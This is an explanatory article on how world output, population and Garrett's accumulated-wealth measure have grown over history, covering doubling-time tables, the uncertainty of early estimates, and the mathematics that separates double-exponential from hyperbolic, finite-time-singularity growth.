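# Doubling times and super-exponential growth in world wealth

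## Growth rates, doubling times and the long-run record

World output is the value of everything that people produce in a year. On current estimates, it has grown more than fifty-thousandfold since farming began, and nearly all of that increase came in the last two centuries. Roughly, and with some long interruptions, each doubling took less time than the one before until the third quarter of the twentieth century, when doubling times stopped shrinking. Growth is called super-exponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking.

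Economists, demographers and physicists have offered several explanations for the acceleration, most of them based on innovation: more people or more wealth produce more new ideas, which then support more people and more wealth. In some of the resulting equations, population or wealth becomes infinite on a definite date. In others, it accelerates forever but stays finite at every date, or it levels off. Choosing between them requires some mathematics and considerable caution about the historical data, much of which scholars have inferred rather than observed.

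### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity X is its proportional change per year. A population that rises from 100 million to 101 million in a year has a growth rate of 1%. In calculus, the growth rate is (1/X) dX/dt, which equals d ln X/dt, the slope of the natural logarithm of X plotted against time.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate r. The quantity then follows

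X(t) = X(0) e^(rt)

and its doubling time T is the time at which e^(rT) equals 2, so that

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

The doubling time of a quantity that grows exponentially does not depend on its starting size, so it takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. By the rule of 70, the doubling time is approximately 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) gives 0.1% a year as the typical growth rate of farming populations before industry. At that rate, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.001 = 693 years, and the rule of 70 gives 700. At 3% a year, a little below the growth rate of the world economy since 2000, the formula gives 23.1 years and the rule 23.3.

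Over a thousand years, growth of 0.1% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7, while growth of 3% a year multiplies it by almost seven trillion. World output today is about $87 trillion in 1990 prices. If it had grown at 3% a year for the last thousand years, world output in 1025 would have been about $13, which is not enough to keep one person alive for the year. So growth at the modern pace must be recent, even if the historical estimates are wrong.

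When the growth rate changes over time, there is no single doubling time, but we can calculate an average from the values at two dates. If a quantity grows from X₁ to X₂ in n years, its average doubling time is n × ln 2 / ln(X₂/X₁), the doubling time it would have had if it had grown at a constant rate.

Acceleration is hard to spot on an ordinary chart, because even growth at a constant rate produces a "hockey stick" that looks flat for a long time and then steep. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, the slope of the line shows the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and super-exponential growth as a line that bends upward. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), plots world output since 10,000 BCE this way, along with the best-fitting straight line, which fits the data poorly. Acceleration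 can also be seen without a chart, in a list of doubling times that get shorter.

### Stocks, flows and output per person

Wealth is a stock, an amount at a given moment, while output is a flow, an amount per year. A family may have $200,000 in savings and an income of $50,000 a year, but we can't say which is larger without choosing a period over which to count the income.

Gross world product (GWP) is a flow, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), which counts only the value each producer adds, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Historians of growth express GWP in international dollars, a notional currency that buys the same goods in every country. The long-run record consists of estimates of output and population. Nobody has a comparable series for wealth, though the atmospheric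 scientist Timothy Garrett derives one from output by adding up the GWP of all past years.

Total output is population multiplied by output per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. Between 1950 and 1973, world population grew by about 1.9% a year and output per person by about 2.9%, so GWP grew by about 4.8% a year. An economy can therefore double in size without output per person rising if its population doubles, which is roughly what happened for most of history.

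### The record since 10,000 BCE

The newest long series, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026), covers the years 1 to 2025 by joining three sources. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward. From 1820 to 1990 it follows growth rates from the Maddison Project, a University of Groningen group that continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Before 1820 it follows the last database Maddison himself published, in 2010.

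The Maddison database begins in the year 1. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) builds on it and extends the series back to the start of farming. The rows below use Roodman's figures up to 1973. For 2025, the GWP figure is Roodman's estimate for 2019 ($73.6 trillion) plus 18.4%, the growth in world output over those six years according to the World Bank. Each doubling time is the average since the row above.

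| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Doubling time of population (years) | Doubling time of GWP (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 15,500 | 14,900 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 990 | 950 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 690 | 420 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 260 | 220 |
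| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 100 | 46 |
| 1973 | 3,923 | 4,081 | 16,009 | 36 | 14 |
| 2025 | 8,200 | 10,600 | 87,200 | 49 | 21 |

The doubling time of GWP falls from roughly fifteen thousand years to fourteen years. The growth rate therefore rises a thousandfold, and no constant rate comes close to describing the record. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses an older series reaching back a million years, finds growth rates spread over five orders of magnitude.

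The doubling time has not fallen steadily. Growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five thousand years before it, and the doubling time lengthened again after 1973.

Comparing growth between fixed dates can hide or exaggerate changes, so it helps to count doublings as well. If doublings of world output are counted back from 2019 in Roodman's series, with interpolation between entries, they end in about 1058, 1520, 1771, 1871, 1904, 1936 and 1962, and then in 1977, 2000 and 2019. The first of these doublings took some twelve centuries, and the next nine took roughly 460, 250, 100, 33, 32, 26, 15, 23 and 19 years. Most of the shortening happened between the Middle Ages and the late nineteenth century. The shortest doubling, fifteen years, ended in 1977.

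Population growth also sped up and then slowed, but somewhat earlier. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the population took nearly seven centuries to double from 250 million to 500 million, which it reached in the middle of the sixteenth century, but only 37 years to double from 2.5 billion to 5 billion, between 1950 and 1987. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the early 1960s and has since halved. Under the United Nations projections used in the article, the doubling that began in 1987 will take about a century and end in the 2080s.

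Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reports that there is still disagreement over whether the long acceleration in growth was one continuous process or a few separate jumps.

### Where the early figures come from

The rows for 1950 onward are based on measurement. By then most countries held censuses and kept national accounts, and the main uncertainty is how to compare prices between countries and across decades. The figures for 1820 to 1950 are reconstructions. Only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and historians later estimated the rest from records of harvests, trade, wages and production. These reconstructions agree reasonably well with one another. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which uses revised methods and new data for many countries, gives a 1,271% rise in world output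 per person between 1820 and 2020. Roodman's older figures imply a rise of 1,257% between 1820 and 2019.

Estimates quickly become less reliable before 1820. A few countries have estimates that go back centuries further. For France, Roodman can draw on wages and prices from records such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. World figures before 1500 are conjecture, produced by multiplying a guess at population by an assumption about income per person.

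Newberry, who compared six population datasets, describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work" and finds that hardly any are independent, because each author adjusts the figures of earlier authors. Many trace back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), whose estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE relies partly on the population density of modern gorillas. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries "little more than guesses". Because the published series share sources, their close agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

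HYDE, a database of past population and land use, supplies the pre-1800 figures in Our World in Data's *Population* (2026). Its margins of error are ±1% for the year 2000, ±10% for 1800, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and close to ±100% for 10,000 BCE, though its compilers warn that these are partly their own judgement. With a 75% margin, the table's figure for the year 1 could be anywhere from 42 to 294 million people. If the population was 100 million, its doubling time over the following millennium drops from 1,500 years to about 700. If it was near the top of the range, population shrank over that millennium and there is no doubling time. The modern rows are much less sensitive to such errors. An error of 10% in the population of 1820 would change the GWP doubling time for 1820 to 1950 by only two or three years.

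Income estimates are even more conjectural. Maddison put bare subsistence at $400 per person a year in 1990 prices, and Roodman assigns that income to each of the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE, which gives the $1.6 billion in the first row. Maddison estimated world income for the years 1 and 1000, and then from 1500 onward. For the early dates in between, Roodman assumes that changes in the logarithm of income were proportional to changes in the logarithm of population.

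The economic historian J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, reached the same result by a different method. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that this relation had always held and used it to infer income from population growth. When population growth is zero, the estimated average income is about $340 a year.

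Both methods rely on Thomas Malthus's argument that in a poor farming society, better harvests lead to more surviving children, and the extra mouths push income back down towards subsistence. De Long defended this reasoning in a reprint of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), while admitting that it amounts to making up data "out of thin air". European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, doubled their numbers about once a generation, growing 2.5% a year, whereas world population grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Scarcity probably explains the slower growth. Skeletons also suggest scarcity. De Long cites heights of about 63 inches for men in preindustrial farming societies, compared with 69 inches both today and before agriculture.

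This is a decent argument that most people were poor, but a much weaker guide to how income changed from one century to the next, where the two methods disagree. On Maddison's figures, income fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000 and rose afterwards. On De Long's, it rose from $404 to $494 over the same period and then barely changed until 1500. De Long's figures give a doubling time for GWP in the first millennium of about 1,100 years, compared with 1,600 on Maddison's. Roodman also doubts that a rule for the ages when the Malthusian limit held can be drawn from the nineteenth century, when incomes were escaping it.

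On either method, early GWP estimates mostly reflect population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, GWP in the table rises 171-fold and population 110-fold, so population accounts for about nine tenths of the growth (again in logarithms). From 1820 to 2025, its share is a little over two fifths. An acceleration that appears in both ancient population and ancient GWP therefore counts as only one piece of evidence.

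The modern end of the record has a different problem, which is that price comparisons handle new goods badly. They can account for cheaper candles, but not for the arrival of electric light. De Long estimated that three quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and in his preferred series he multiplied income growth since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he called "somewhat arbitrary". This adjustment shortens the average doubling time of his GWP estimates between 1800 and 2000 from 34 years to 25. Roodman leaves it out, arguing that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800 and that nobody knows by how much. Correcting only the last two centuries would make the acceleration look sharper than it was.

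## Measuring world wealth, its rate of return and its innovation rate

*No way out?* (Garrett, 2012) counts all past GWP as the world's wealth and subtracts nothing. The total therefore includes bread that people ate in the Middle Ages and houses that fell down centuries ago.

This measure differs greatly from what economists mean by wealth, but anyone with a GWP series can calculate it. It also yields a rate of return and an innovation rate, which Garrett uses to describe how growth has sped up.

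### The definitions and the identity that links them

Let Y be GWP and C accumulated wealth. Each year C grows by exactly that year's GWP:

dC/dt = Y.

The rate of return η (the Greek letter eta) is this year's GWP as a share of C, and also the growth rate of C:

η = Y/C = d ln C/dt.

A savings account whose owner never withdraws anything works the same way. If it holds $1,000 and earns $20, its rate of return and its growth rate are both 2%.

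The innovation rate is the growth rate of η, or d ln η/dt. If η rises from 2% to 2.02% in a year, the innovation rate is 1% a year. The calculation uses no data on inventions, patents or research, and Garrett (2016), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, admits that the name "might seem a bit arbitrary". The name reflects the idea that an economy with a constant η is growing by inertia and needs real innovation to raise η. A constant positive innovation rate would make C grow double-exponentially.

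The growth rate of GWP follows from these definitions. Since Y = ηC, taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln η + ln C. Differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln Y/dt = d ln η/dt + d ln C/dt,

and the last term is η. Therefore

GWP growth = rate of return + innovation rate.

We can check this for the 1970s with figures from *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (Garrett, 2012). GWP rose from $15.3 trillion in 1970 to $22.2 trillion in 1980 (in 2005 dollars), a growth rate of ln(22.2/15.3)/10, or 3.72% a year. Over the same decade η rose from 1.37% to 1.70%, so the innovation rate was ln(1.70/1.37)/10, or 2.16% a year. Adding the average η of about 1.53% gives 3.69%. The small gap comes from rounding and from averaging η over only three dates. The two sides have to agree because of how Garrett defines the terms, so the match is not evidence for any theory of growth.

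The identity splits GWP growth into a rate of return and an innovation rate. *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2020) reports average GWP growth of 2.88% a year between 1980 and 2010, made up of a 2.06% rate of return and 0.82% innovation. Between 2010 and 2017, growth averaged 2.78% a year, made up of a 2.33% rate of return and 0.45% innovation. Growth was almost as fast in the second period, but innovation's share of it was much smaller.

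### Where the total starts

Calculating C requires GWP for every year and a starting value for C. Garrett and colleagues begin in the year 1, using Maddison's estimates and a smooth curve to fill the gaps. To estimate the starting value, which accounts for everything produced before then, they assume that C was growing as fast as population, at 0.059% a year. Since C = Y/η, they divide their GWP estimate for the year 1 ($0.147 trillion in 2010 dollars) by 0.00059 and get $250 trillion.

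The starting value equals about 1,700 years of output at the year 1 level, but only 7% of the 2017 total. More than half of that total dates from after 1980, so the ancient figures barely affect the modern ones. If the starting value were twice as large, the rate of return η for 2010 to 2017 would be about 2.2% instead of 2.33%.

Hanley (2025), in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, rebuilt the series back to 14,000 BCE from the historian Ian Morris's estimates of how much energy people used. The resulting curve for C is surprisingly close to Garrett's. Starting 150,000 years ago would add only about $9 trillion. This supports the choice of starting date more than it supports the ancient figures themselves, because Hanley's early output estimates mostly follow population estimates, which are largely guesswork.

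Hanley also objects to Garrett's currency conversions. Garrett uses market exchange rates, which give goods in poor countries a lower value than the international dollars used in the long-run record. But for years before 1970, Garrett and colleagues divide Maddison's figures by a constant 1.205, so the choice doesn't affect early growth rates.

### From a 300-year doubling time to a 30-year one

If current rates held, wealth C would double in ln 2/η years, and its rate of return η would double in ln 2 divided by the innovation rate. Garrett reports that wealth would have taken about 200 years to double at the rates of return of the late 1800s, and would take about 30 years at today's.

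However, *Energy, innovation, and growth* (Garrett, 2014) puts the rate of return in the late 1800s at about 0.2% a year, which implies a doubling time of nearly 350 years. Adding up Roodman's GWP series, with Garrett's rule for the starting value, largely resolves the conflict. This gives an η of 0.71% for 1950, matching Garrett's figure. It gives 0.22% for 1871 and 0.35% for 1895, or doubling times of about 310 and 200 years. Both of Garrett's figures are therefore reasonable, but for different decades. The table uses this calculation for the first two rows and figures from Garrett and colleagues for the rest.

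| Year | η (% a year) | Doubling time of C (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 0.22 | 310 |
| 1895 | 0.35 | 200 |
| 1950 | 0.71 | 98 |
| 1970 | 1.37 | 51 |
| 1990 | 1.93 | 36 |
| 2008 | 2.24 | 31 |
| 2019 | 2.4 | 29 |

The nineteenth-century rows are much less reliable than the others. In 1871 the assumed starting value still makes up a quarter of C, and doubling that value would lengthen the doubling time from 310 years to about 390.

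Garrett identifies two golden periods of innovation. η doubled in about 40 years in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and in about 20 years between 1950 and 1970. Innovation was much slower in the 1930s and the 2000s. From 1990 to 2008 the innovation rate averaged 0.8% a year, which would double η in 84 years. At the rate for 2010 to 2017, doubling would take about 150 years. In Garrett's account, new reserves of coal and oil set off the fast periods, and innovation slowed as depletion caught up with discovery.

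Garrett concluded in 2012 that, with innovation nearly stagnant, both wealth (C) and GWP would grow by about 2.2% a year over the following decade or so. From 2010 to 2017, wealth grew by 2.33% a year, close to his forecast. GWP grew faster, by 2.78% a year, because the innovation rate was still above zero.

### Market wealth and market returns

Economists usually measure wealth by what today's assets would sell for. A national balance sheet lists a country's houses, land, factories, shares and loans, and subtracts its debts. Loans between residents cancel out, since the lender's asset is the borrower's debt. A related measure, the capital stock, adds up investment in buildings, machines and other lasting assets and subtracts wear and tear.

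C is far larger than either. *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2022) puts it at $3,547 trillion in 2019, or about $460,000 for every person then alive. That is about ten times the paper's figure for the world's physical capital. Most of the difference consists of things that people used up long ago, so nobody could sell them. Adding the output of the six years since brings C to roughly $4,100 trillion in 2025, with η still about 2.4%.

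The measures have also grown at different rates. In the data that Garrett and colleagues use, GWP multiplied by 4.5 between 1970 and 2019, physical capital by 7.9 and C by only 2.7. The implied return on the world's wealth, GWP divided by wealth, therefore fell by over 40% if wealth is measured as physical capital, but rose by two thirds, to a record high, if it is measured as C.

Despite its name, η is not a return that any saver can earn. An investor's return is an asset's income plus any rise in its price, divided by what the investor paid. η instead divides all of GWP, including wages, by a total that includes centuries of past consumption, such as meals.

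Market wealth also depends on interest rates, which have no direct effect on C. Suppose a field brings in $5,000 a year in rent. It is worth $100,000 to a buyer who wants a 5% return. If interest rates fall and buyers settle for 2.5%, it is worth $200,000. The owner is twice as rich and the next buyer earns half the return, but the field grows no more wheat. Inflation-adjusted interest rates in rich countries fell for most of the four decades after the early 1980s, which tends to push asset prices up and new buyers' returns down, and η rose over the same decades.

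War can also make the measures diverge. Bombing a city destroys market wealth but does not reduce C, and rebuilding the city adds to C again. As Hanley points out, C must rise every year as long as anyone produces anything.

### Counting consumption as wealth

In standard growth models, output is either invested, which adds to capital, or consumed, which does not. Garrett rejects this division, arguing that no part of a physical system is isolated from the rest, so what people consume must affect what comes later. For example, our ancestors could not have raised children without eating. Entertainment from a century ago still shapes what audiences enjoy, and architects still borrow from ancient Greece.

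Garrett and colleagues also argue that the standard accounts write off past production too quickly. They treat consumption as a kind of capital that wears out very fast and combine it with ordinary depreciation. Annual output averaged about 24% of the capital stock over their fifty years, while the stock grew by only 4% a year. On this reasoning, the other 20% must have disappeared each year, so past production loses half its value in ln 2/0.20, or about 3.5 years. They find this preposterous, since the benefits of the alphabet or the first personal computers have lasted far longer. They borrow a term from astronomy and call the value missing from the accounts "dark value".

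The 3.5 years is an average over goods as different as sandwiches and bridges, though. Standard accounts write off the sandwich at once and the bridge over many decades, which seems about right for both. C also includes the price of every loaf the Romans baked but almost nothing for their alphabet, because GWP counts what people pay for, and Garrett and colleagues themselves suggest that markets cannot put a price on such innovations. Market prices do miss much of the value of what the past has left us, and adding up old prices doesn't recover it.

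Economists object that used-up goods can't help to produce anything further. Resurfacing a road every ten years adds to C each time, though there is still only one road. Gross world product (GWP) is "gross" because it doesn't subtract the cost of replacing what wore out. Hanley, who is otherwise sympathetic to Garrett's approach, worries that too much of modern GWP is "churn", the replacement of goods that manufacturers design to have short lives.

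Garrett and colleagues concede much of this. Old technologies become obsolete, storms and rust destroy infrastructure, and once a restaurant customer has eaten, "the meal is gone". They allow that C may overestimate the true total, but they argue that this would not matter if a steady share of output went into lasting additions, because capital would then be a fixed fraction of C and grow at the same rate.

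This is a fair point in principle, but the data in their later paper go against it. Over fifty years, physical capital grew by a factor of 7.9 and C by a factor of 2.7, so the ratio of capital to C nearly tripled. Garrett and colleagues can reply that measured capital leaves out people and culture, which their idea of wealth includes. But then there is no independent measure of lasting wealth to compare C with. That leaves the empirical argument that world energy use has risen almost in step with C since 1970.

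### The lag built into η

η and the innovation rate could be good measures of acceleration even if C is a poor measure of wealth. A simple test is to calculate them for a case where nothing is accelerating.

Suppose GWP grows at a constant rate g. By the identity, the innovation rate is then g − η. Whenever η is below g the innovation rate is positive and η rises, even though GWP growth is perfectly steady. Written out, the equation is

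dη/dt = η(g − η),

and its solution, starting from η₀, is

η(t) = g / [1 + (g/η₀ − 1) e^(−gt)].

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at g.

Suppose a world has grown by 0.1% a year for so long that η has settled at 0.1%. Output is 1 unit a year and C is 1,000 units. GWP growth then jumps to 3% a year and stays there.

| Years after the jump | GWP growth (% a year) | η (% a year) | Innovation rate (% a year) | Doubling time of C (years) |
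|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 690 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 2.60 | 170 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 56 |
| 150 | 3.0 | 2.27 | 0.73 | 31 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 25 |

After fifty years, output has multiplied by 4.5, but C has grown by only 12%, because the old stock of 1,000 units is much larger than what the economy has produced since. Output therefore keeps rising as a share of C. η takes 112 years to get halfway to 3%, and about 185 to get nine tenths of the way.

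All the acceleration in this example happened on the first day. Yet the innovation rate stays above 2% a year for more than 80 years, and the doubling time of C shrinks for two centuries, so by definition C grows super-exponentially throughout. GWP grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of 23 years.

The twentieth-century record looks much like this. According to Garrett, GWP grew by between 4% and 5% a year from 1950 to 1970. Starting from the 1950 value of 0.71% and assuming steady growth of 4.5%, the formula gives an η of 1.42% for 1970, compared with a recorded value of 1.37%. GWP growth therefore did not have to accelerate between 1950 and 1970 to produce the fastest doubling of η in history, because its rate was already well above η in 1950. Similarly, in the earlier golden period, GWP doubled between 1871 and 1904, an average growth rate of 2.1% a year, and steady growth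 at that rate is enough to double η in about 40 years.

After the 1970s, GWP growth slowed to around 3% a year, but η kept rising and the innovation rate stayed positive because growth was still above η. A rising η therefore does not show that GWP growth is accelerating. Even if GWP had grown by only 3% a year from 1950 onwards, η would have risen to 1.9% by 2008, about four fifths of the recorded rise to 2.24%.

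Garrett recognizes that η depends on past growth, and regards this inertia as a reason to trust forecasts based on it. But because of this inertia, a positive innovation rate shows only that GWP growth sped up at some time, possibly long ago. If GWP had always grown at the same rate, η would equal that rate and the innovation rate would be zero. To find out when growth sped up, we have to look at the growth rate of GWP itself.

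η also lags behind GWP growth when growth slows. If GWP growth settled at 2% a year from now on, the innovation rate would drop to about −0.4% and η would drift down from 2.4% towards 2% for decades, while output doubled every 35 years.

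## When accelerating growth reaches infinity and when it does not

If the innovation rate stays constant and positive, wealth grows ever faster but remains finite at every date. Wealth becomes infinite on a definite date only if the innovation rate rises without limit, as it does when the rate of return grows as a power of wealth. The two kinds of growth can look much the same for decades or even centuries.

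### A constant innovation rate

Call the constant innovation rate ν (the Greek letter nu). By definition d ln η/dt = ν, so the rate of return grows exponentially from its starting value η₀:

η(t) = η₀ e^(νt).

Since η is the growth rate of accumulated wealth C, adding up η over time gives the rise in the logarithm of C:

ln C(t) − ln C₀ = ∫₀ᵗ η₀ e^(νs) ds = (η₀/ν)(e^(νt) − 1).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

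C(t) = C₀ exp[(η₀/ν)(e^(νt) − 1)].

This is called double-exponential growth because the exponent itself contains an exponential. Garrett (2013), in *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth*, gives the same formula and describes such wealth as growing "explosively or super-exponentially". "Explosively" could mislead, because wealth never becomes infinite under this formula. At any date e^(νt) is finite, and so is its exponential.

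As ν approaches zero, (e^(νt) − 1)/ν approaches t, and the formula reduces to plain exponential growth, C₀ e^(η₀t). If ν is negative, wealth levels off. For example, if η started at 2.4% and fell by 1% of its value each year, C could never grow by more than a factor of e^2.4, about 11.

Wealth never becomes infinite in this model, but it still grows to absurd levels. With η₀ = 1% and ν = 2%, wealth multiplies by 24 in the first hundred years, compared with 2.7 for exponential growth at 1%. It multiplies by over 400 billion in two hundred years and by about 10^87 in three hundred, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

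GWP accelerates as well. Its growth rate is η + ν, which in this example rises from 3% a year to 9.4% over the first century. In the earlier example, where GWP growth jumped to 3% and stayed there, the innovation rate was also positive but faded towards zero. The innovation rate can stay constant only if GWP growth speeds up forever.

### A growth rate that rises with size

Now suppose that the rate of return depends on how much wealth there already is:

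η = η₀ (C/C₀)^B,

where B is a positive constant. If B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever wealth doubles. If B = 0.5, it rises by 41%. Economists who favour such equations argue that a larger economy produces more ideas.

Write x for C/C₀. Since dC/dt = ηC,

dx/dt = η₀ x^(1+B).

Dividing by x^(1+B) and integrating from the start, where x = 1, gives

(1 − x^(−B))/B = η₀t,

and solving for wealth gives

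C(t) = C₀ (1 − Bη₀t)^(−1/B).

The bracket shrinks to zero at

t* = 1/(Bη₀),

and wealth becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity. The innovation rate is not constant here. Taking logarithms of η = η₀(C/C₀)^B and differentiating shows that it equals Bη, so it rises along with η, without limit.

The table compares hyperbolic growth with B = 1 to the double-exponential example above. Both start with a growth rate of 1% a year.

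| Year | C/C₀, double-exponential | η (% a year) | C/C₀, hyperbolic | η (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 12 | 6.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 23 | 7.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 24 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |
| 200 | 435 billion | 55 | – | – |

The double-exponential path is ahead for more than ninety years, so growing faster early on is no sign that a path will reach infinity.

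Any positive B, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2001) make this point in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, where they derive the same equation for population. With η₀ = 1% and B = 0.01, wealth reaches infinity after 10,000 years. After the first century it has multiplied by 2.73, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth, a difference too small for any historical estimate to detect.

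### Adding up the doublings

Doubling times shrink towards zero in both kinds of growth. Wealth becomes infinite if and only if infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

In the hyperbolic example, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. The total is 99.9 years after ten doublings and never exceeds 100, however many more follow. For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With B = 0.1, each takes 93% as long as the last, and all of them together take 1,000 years.

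In the double-exponential example, the doublings take about 43, 23, 16 and 12 years. Setting C/C₀ = 2^n in the formula and solving for time gives the date of the nth doubling:

t_n = (1/ν) ln(1 + n ν ln 2/η₀).

A logarithm rises ever more slowly, but it has no upper limit. Ten doublings take 135 years, a hundred take 247 and a million take about 707. After the first few, the nth doubling takes roughly 50/n years, so the sum behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows beyond any bound. (The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, the next four terms do too, and so do the next eight.)

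The two cases differ because each doubling of wealth adds a constant amount to the growth rate in the double-exponential case and multiplies it by a constant factor in the hyperbolic case. With the numbers above, the double-exponential growth rate rises by ν ln 2, or about 1.4 percentage points, with each doubling, from 1% to 2.4%, 3.8% and 5.2%. The hyperbolic growth rate goes from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%.

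*Blow–up and Superexponential Growth in Superlinear Volterra Equations* (Appleby and Patterson, 2017) describes a proof by Brunner and Yang that applies the same reasoning to equations in which growth depends on the past. The proof uses the times at which a solution reaches R, R², R³ and so on, for some fixed R above 1. The gaps between these times always shrink to zero, but the solution becomes infinite only if the gaps add up to a finite total.

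When growth depends only on present size, a single integral settles the matter. If du/dt = F(u) and F is positive, the time needed to get from u₀ to infinity is

T = ∫ du/F(u), taken from u₀ to infinity.

The solution becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the integral is finite, which Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, calls an Osgood-type condition. For hyperbolic growth, the integral equals 1/(Bη₀), which matches t*. For double-exponential growth, the growth rate can be written as η₀ + ν ln(C/C₀), which makes the integral infinite.

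Double-exponential growth is close to the boundary by this test. If the growth rate rose with the square of the logarithm of wealth, instead of the logarithm itself, the integral would be finite. The square of a logarithm eventually rises more slowly than any positive power of wealth, so some growth slower than hyperbolic also reaches infinity in finite time.

### One equation for all the cases

A single equation covers exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth, as well as growth whose acceleration fades. For the growth rate g of any quantity, it is

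d ln g/dt = a + bg.

The constant a is the part of the change in g that does not depend on the current growth rate, and b measures how strongly growth feeds back into further acceleration. For accumulated wealth, g is η and the left-hand side is the innovation rate. Double-exponential growth has a = ν and b = 0, while hyperbolic growth has a = 0 and b = B.

The equation is easiest to solve for 1/g, which is a length of time, about 1.44 times the doubling time at the current growth rate:

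d(1/g)/dt = −a(1/g) − b.

When a is zero and b is positive, 1/g falls by b years every year, a straight line that hits zero on a definite date. When b is zero and a is positive, 1/g falls by a constant percentage each year and never gets to zero. If neither constant is zero, the solution is

1/g(t) = (1/g₀ + b/a) e^(−at) − b/a.

If a and b are both positive, 1/g reaches zero, so the growth rate g becomes infinite, at t* = (1/a) ln[1 + a/(bg₀)]. If a is positive and b is negative, g levels off at a/|b|.

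| a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | exponential growth |
| positive | zero | double-exponential growth, finite at every date |
| zero or positive | positive | infinite at a finite date |
| positive | negative | growth rate levels off at a/\|b\| |

Double-exponential growth requires b to be exactly zero. In the earlier example, with g₀ = 1% and a = 2%, the quantity becomes infinite after 265 years if b is 0.01, while the growth rate levels off at 200% a year if b is −0.01. But after a century, the growth rates in these two cases are still only 7.6% and 7.2%, compared with 7.4% for b = 0. Observing a long acceleration therefore tells us little about whether the quantity would eventually become infinite.

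The table leaves out negative values of a, which can make the outcome depend on the starting growth rate. Suppose a = −1% and b = 1. A quantity that starts growing at 2% a year becomes infinite in 69 years. If it starts at 0.5% a year, its growth dies away before the quantity doubles. Lecture notes from NYU (2026) state that an equation that allows infinite solutions "may not require all solutions to blow up."

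Exponential growth is even more delicate if it needs a and b both to be zero. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reviews economic models meant to explain technological progress and finds that they usually give constant exponential growth only if some parameter has one exact value. Even the smallest change in that parameter sends growth towards infinity or zero. However, a negative b avoids the problem, because growth returns to a/|b| after a disturbance. Davidson discusses a model by Peretto with a comparable balancing mechanism, in which new firms dilute research spending at just the rate needed to keep growth steady. If a law banned new firms, output in that model would become infinite at a finite date.

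### A case that levels off

Garrett's 2013 theory has a negative b. It gives the innovation rate as

d ln η/dt = η_tech − 2η,

where η_tech is the rate of technological change. He derives the −2 from a physical argument that past growth dilutes new growth. In the notation above, a = η_tech and b = −2, so η levels off at half of η_tech.

In Garrett's example, η starts at 1% a year and η_tech stays at 4%. The solution is then

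η(t) = 2% / (1 + e^(−0.04t)),

an S-shaped curve that rises towards 2%. GWP growth is η plus the innovation rate, or 4% − η.

| Year | η (% a year) | Innovation rate (% a year) | GWP growth (% a year) | Doubling time of C at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 69 |
| 25 | 1.46 | 1.08 | 2.54 | 47 |
| 50 | 1.76 | 0.48 | 2.24 | 39 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 2.04 | 35 |

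Wealth grows super-exponentially throughout, yet GWP growth slows from 3% to 2%. This is possible because GWP growth in general equals a + (1 + b)η, so it rises with η when b is above −1 and falls as η rises when b is below −1. When b is exactly −1, GWP growth is constant, which is the steady-growth case in which η appeared to accelerate for two centuries.

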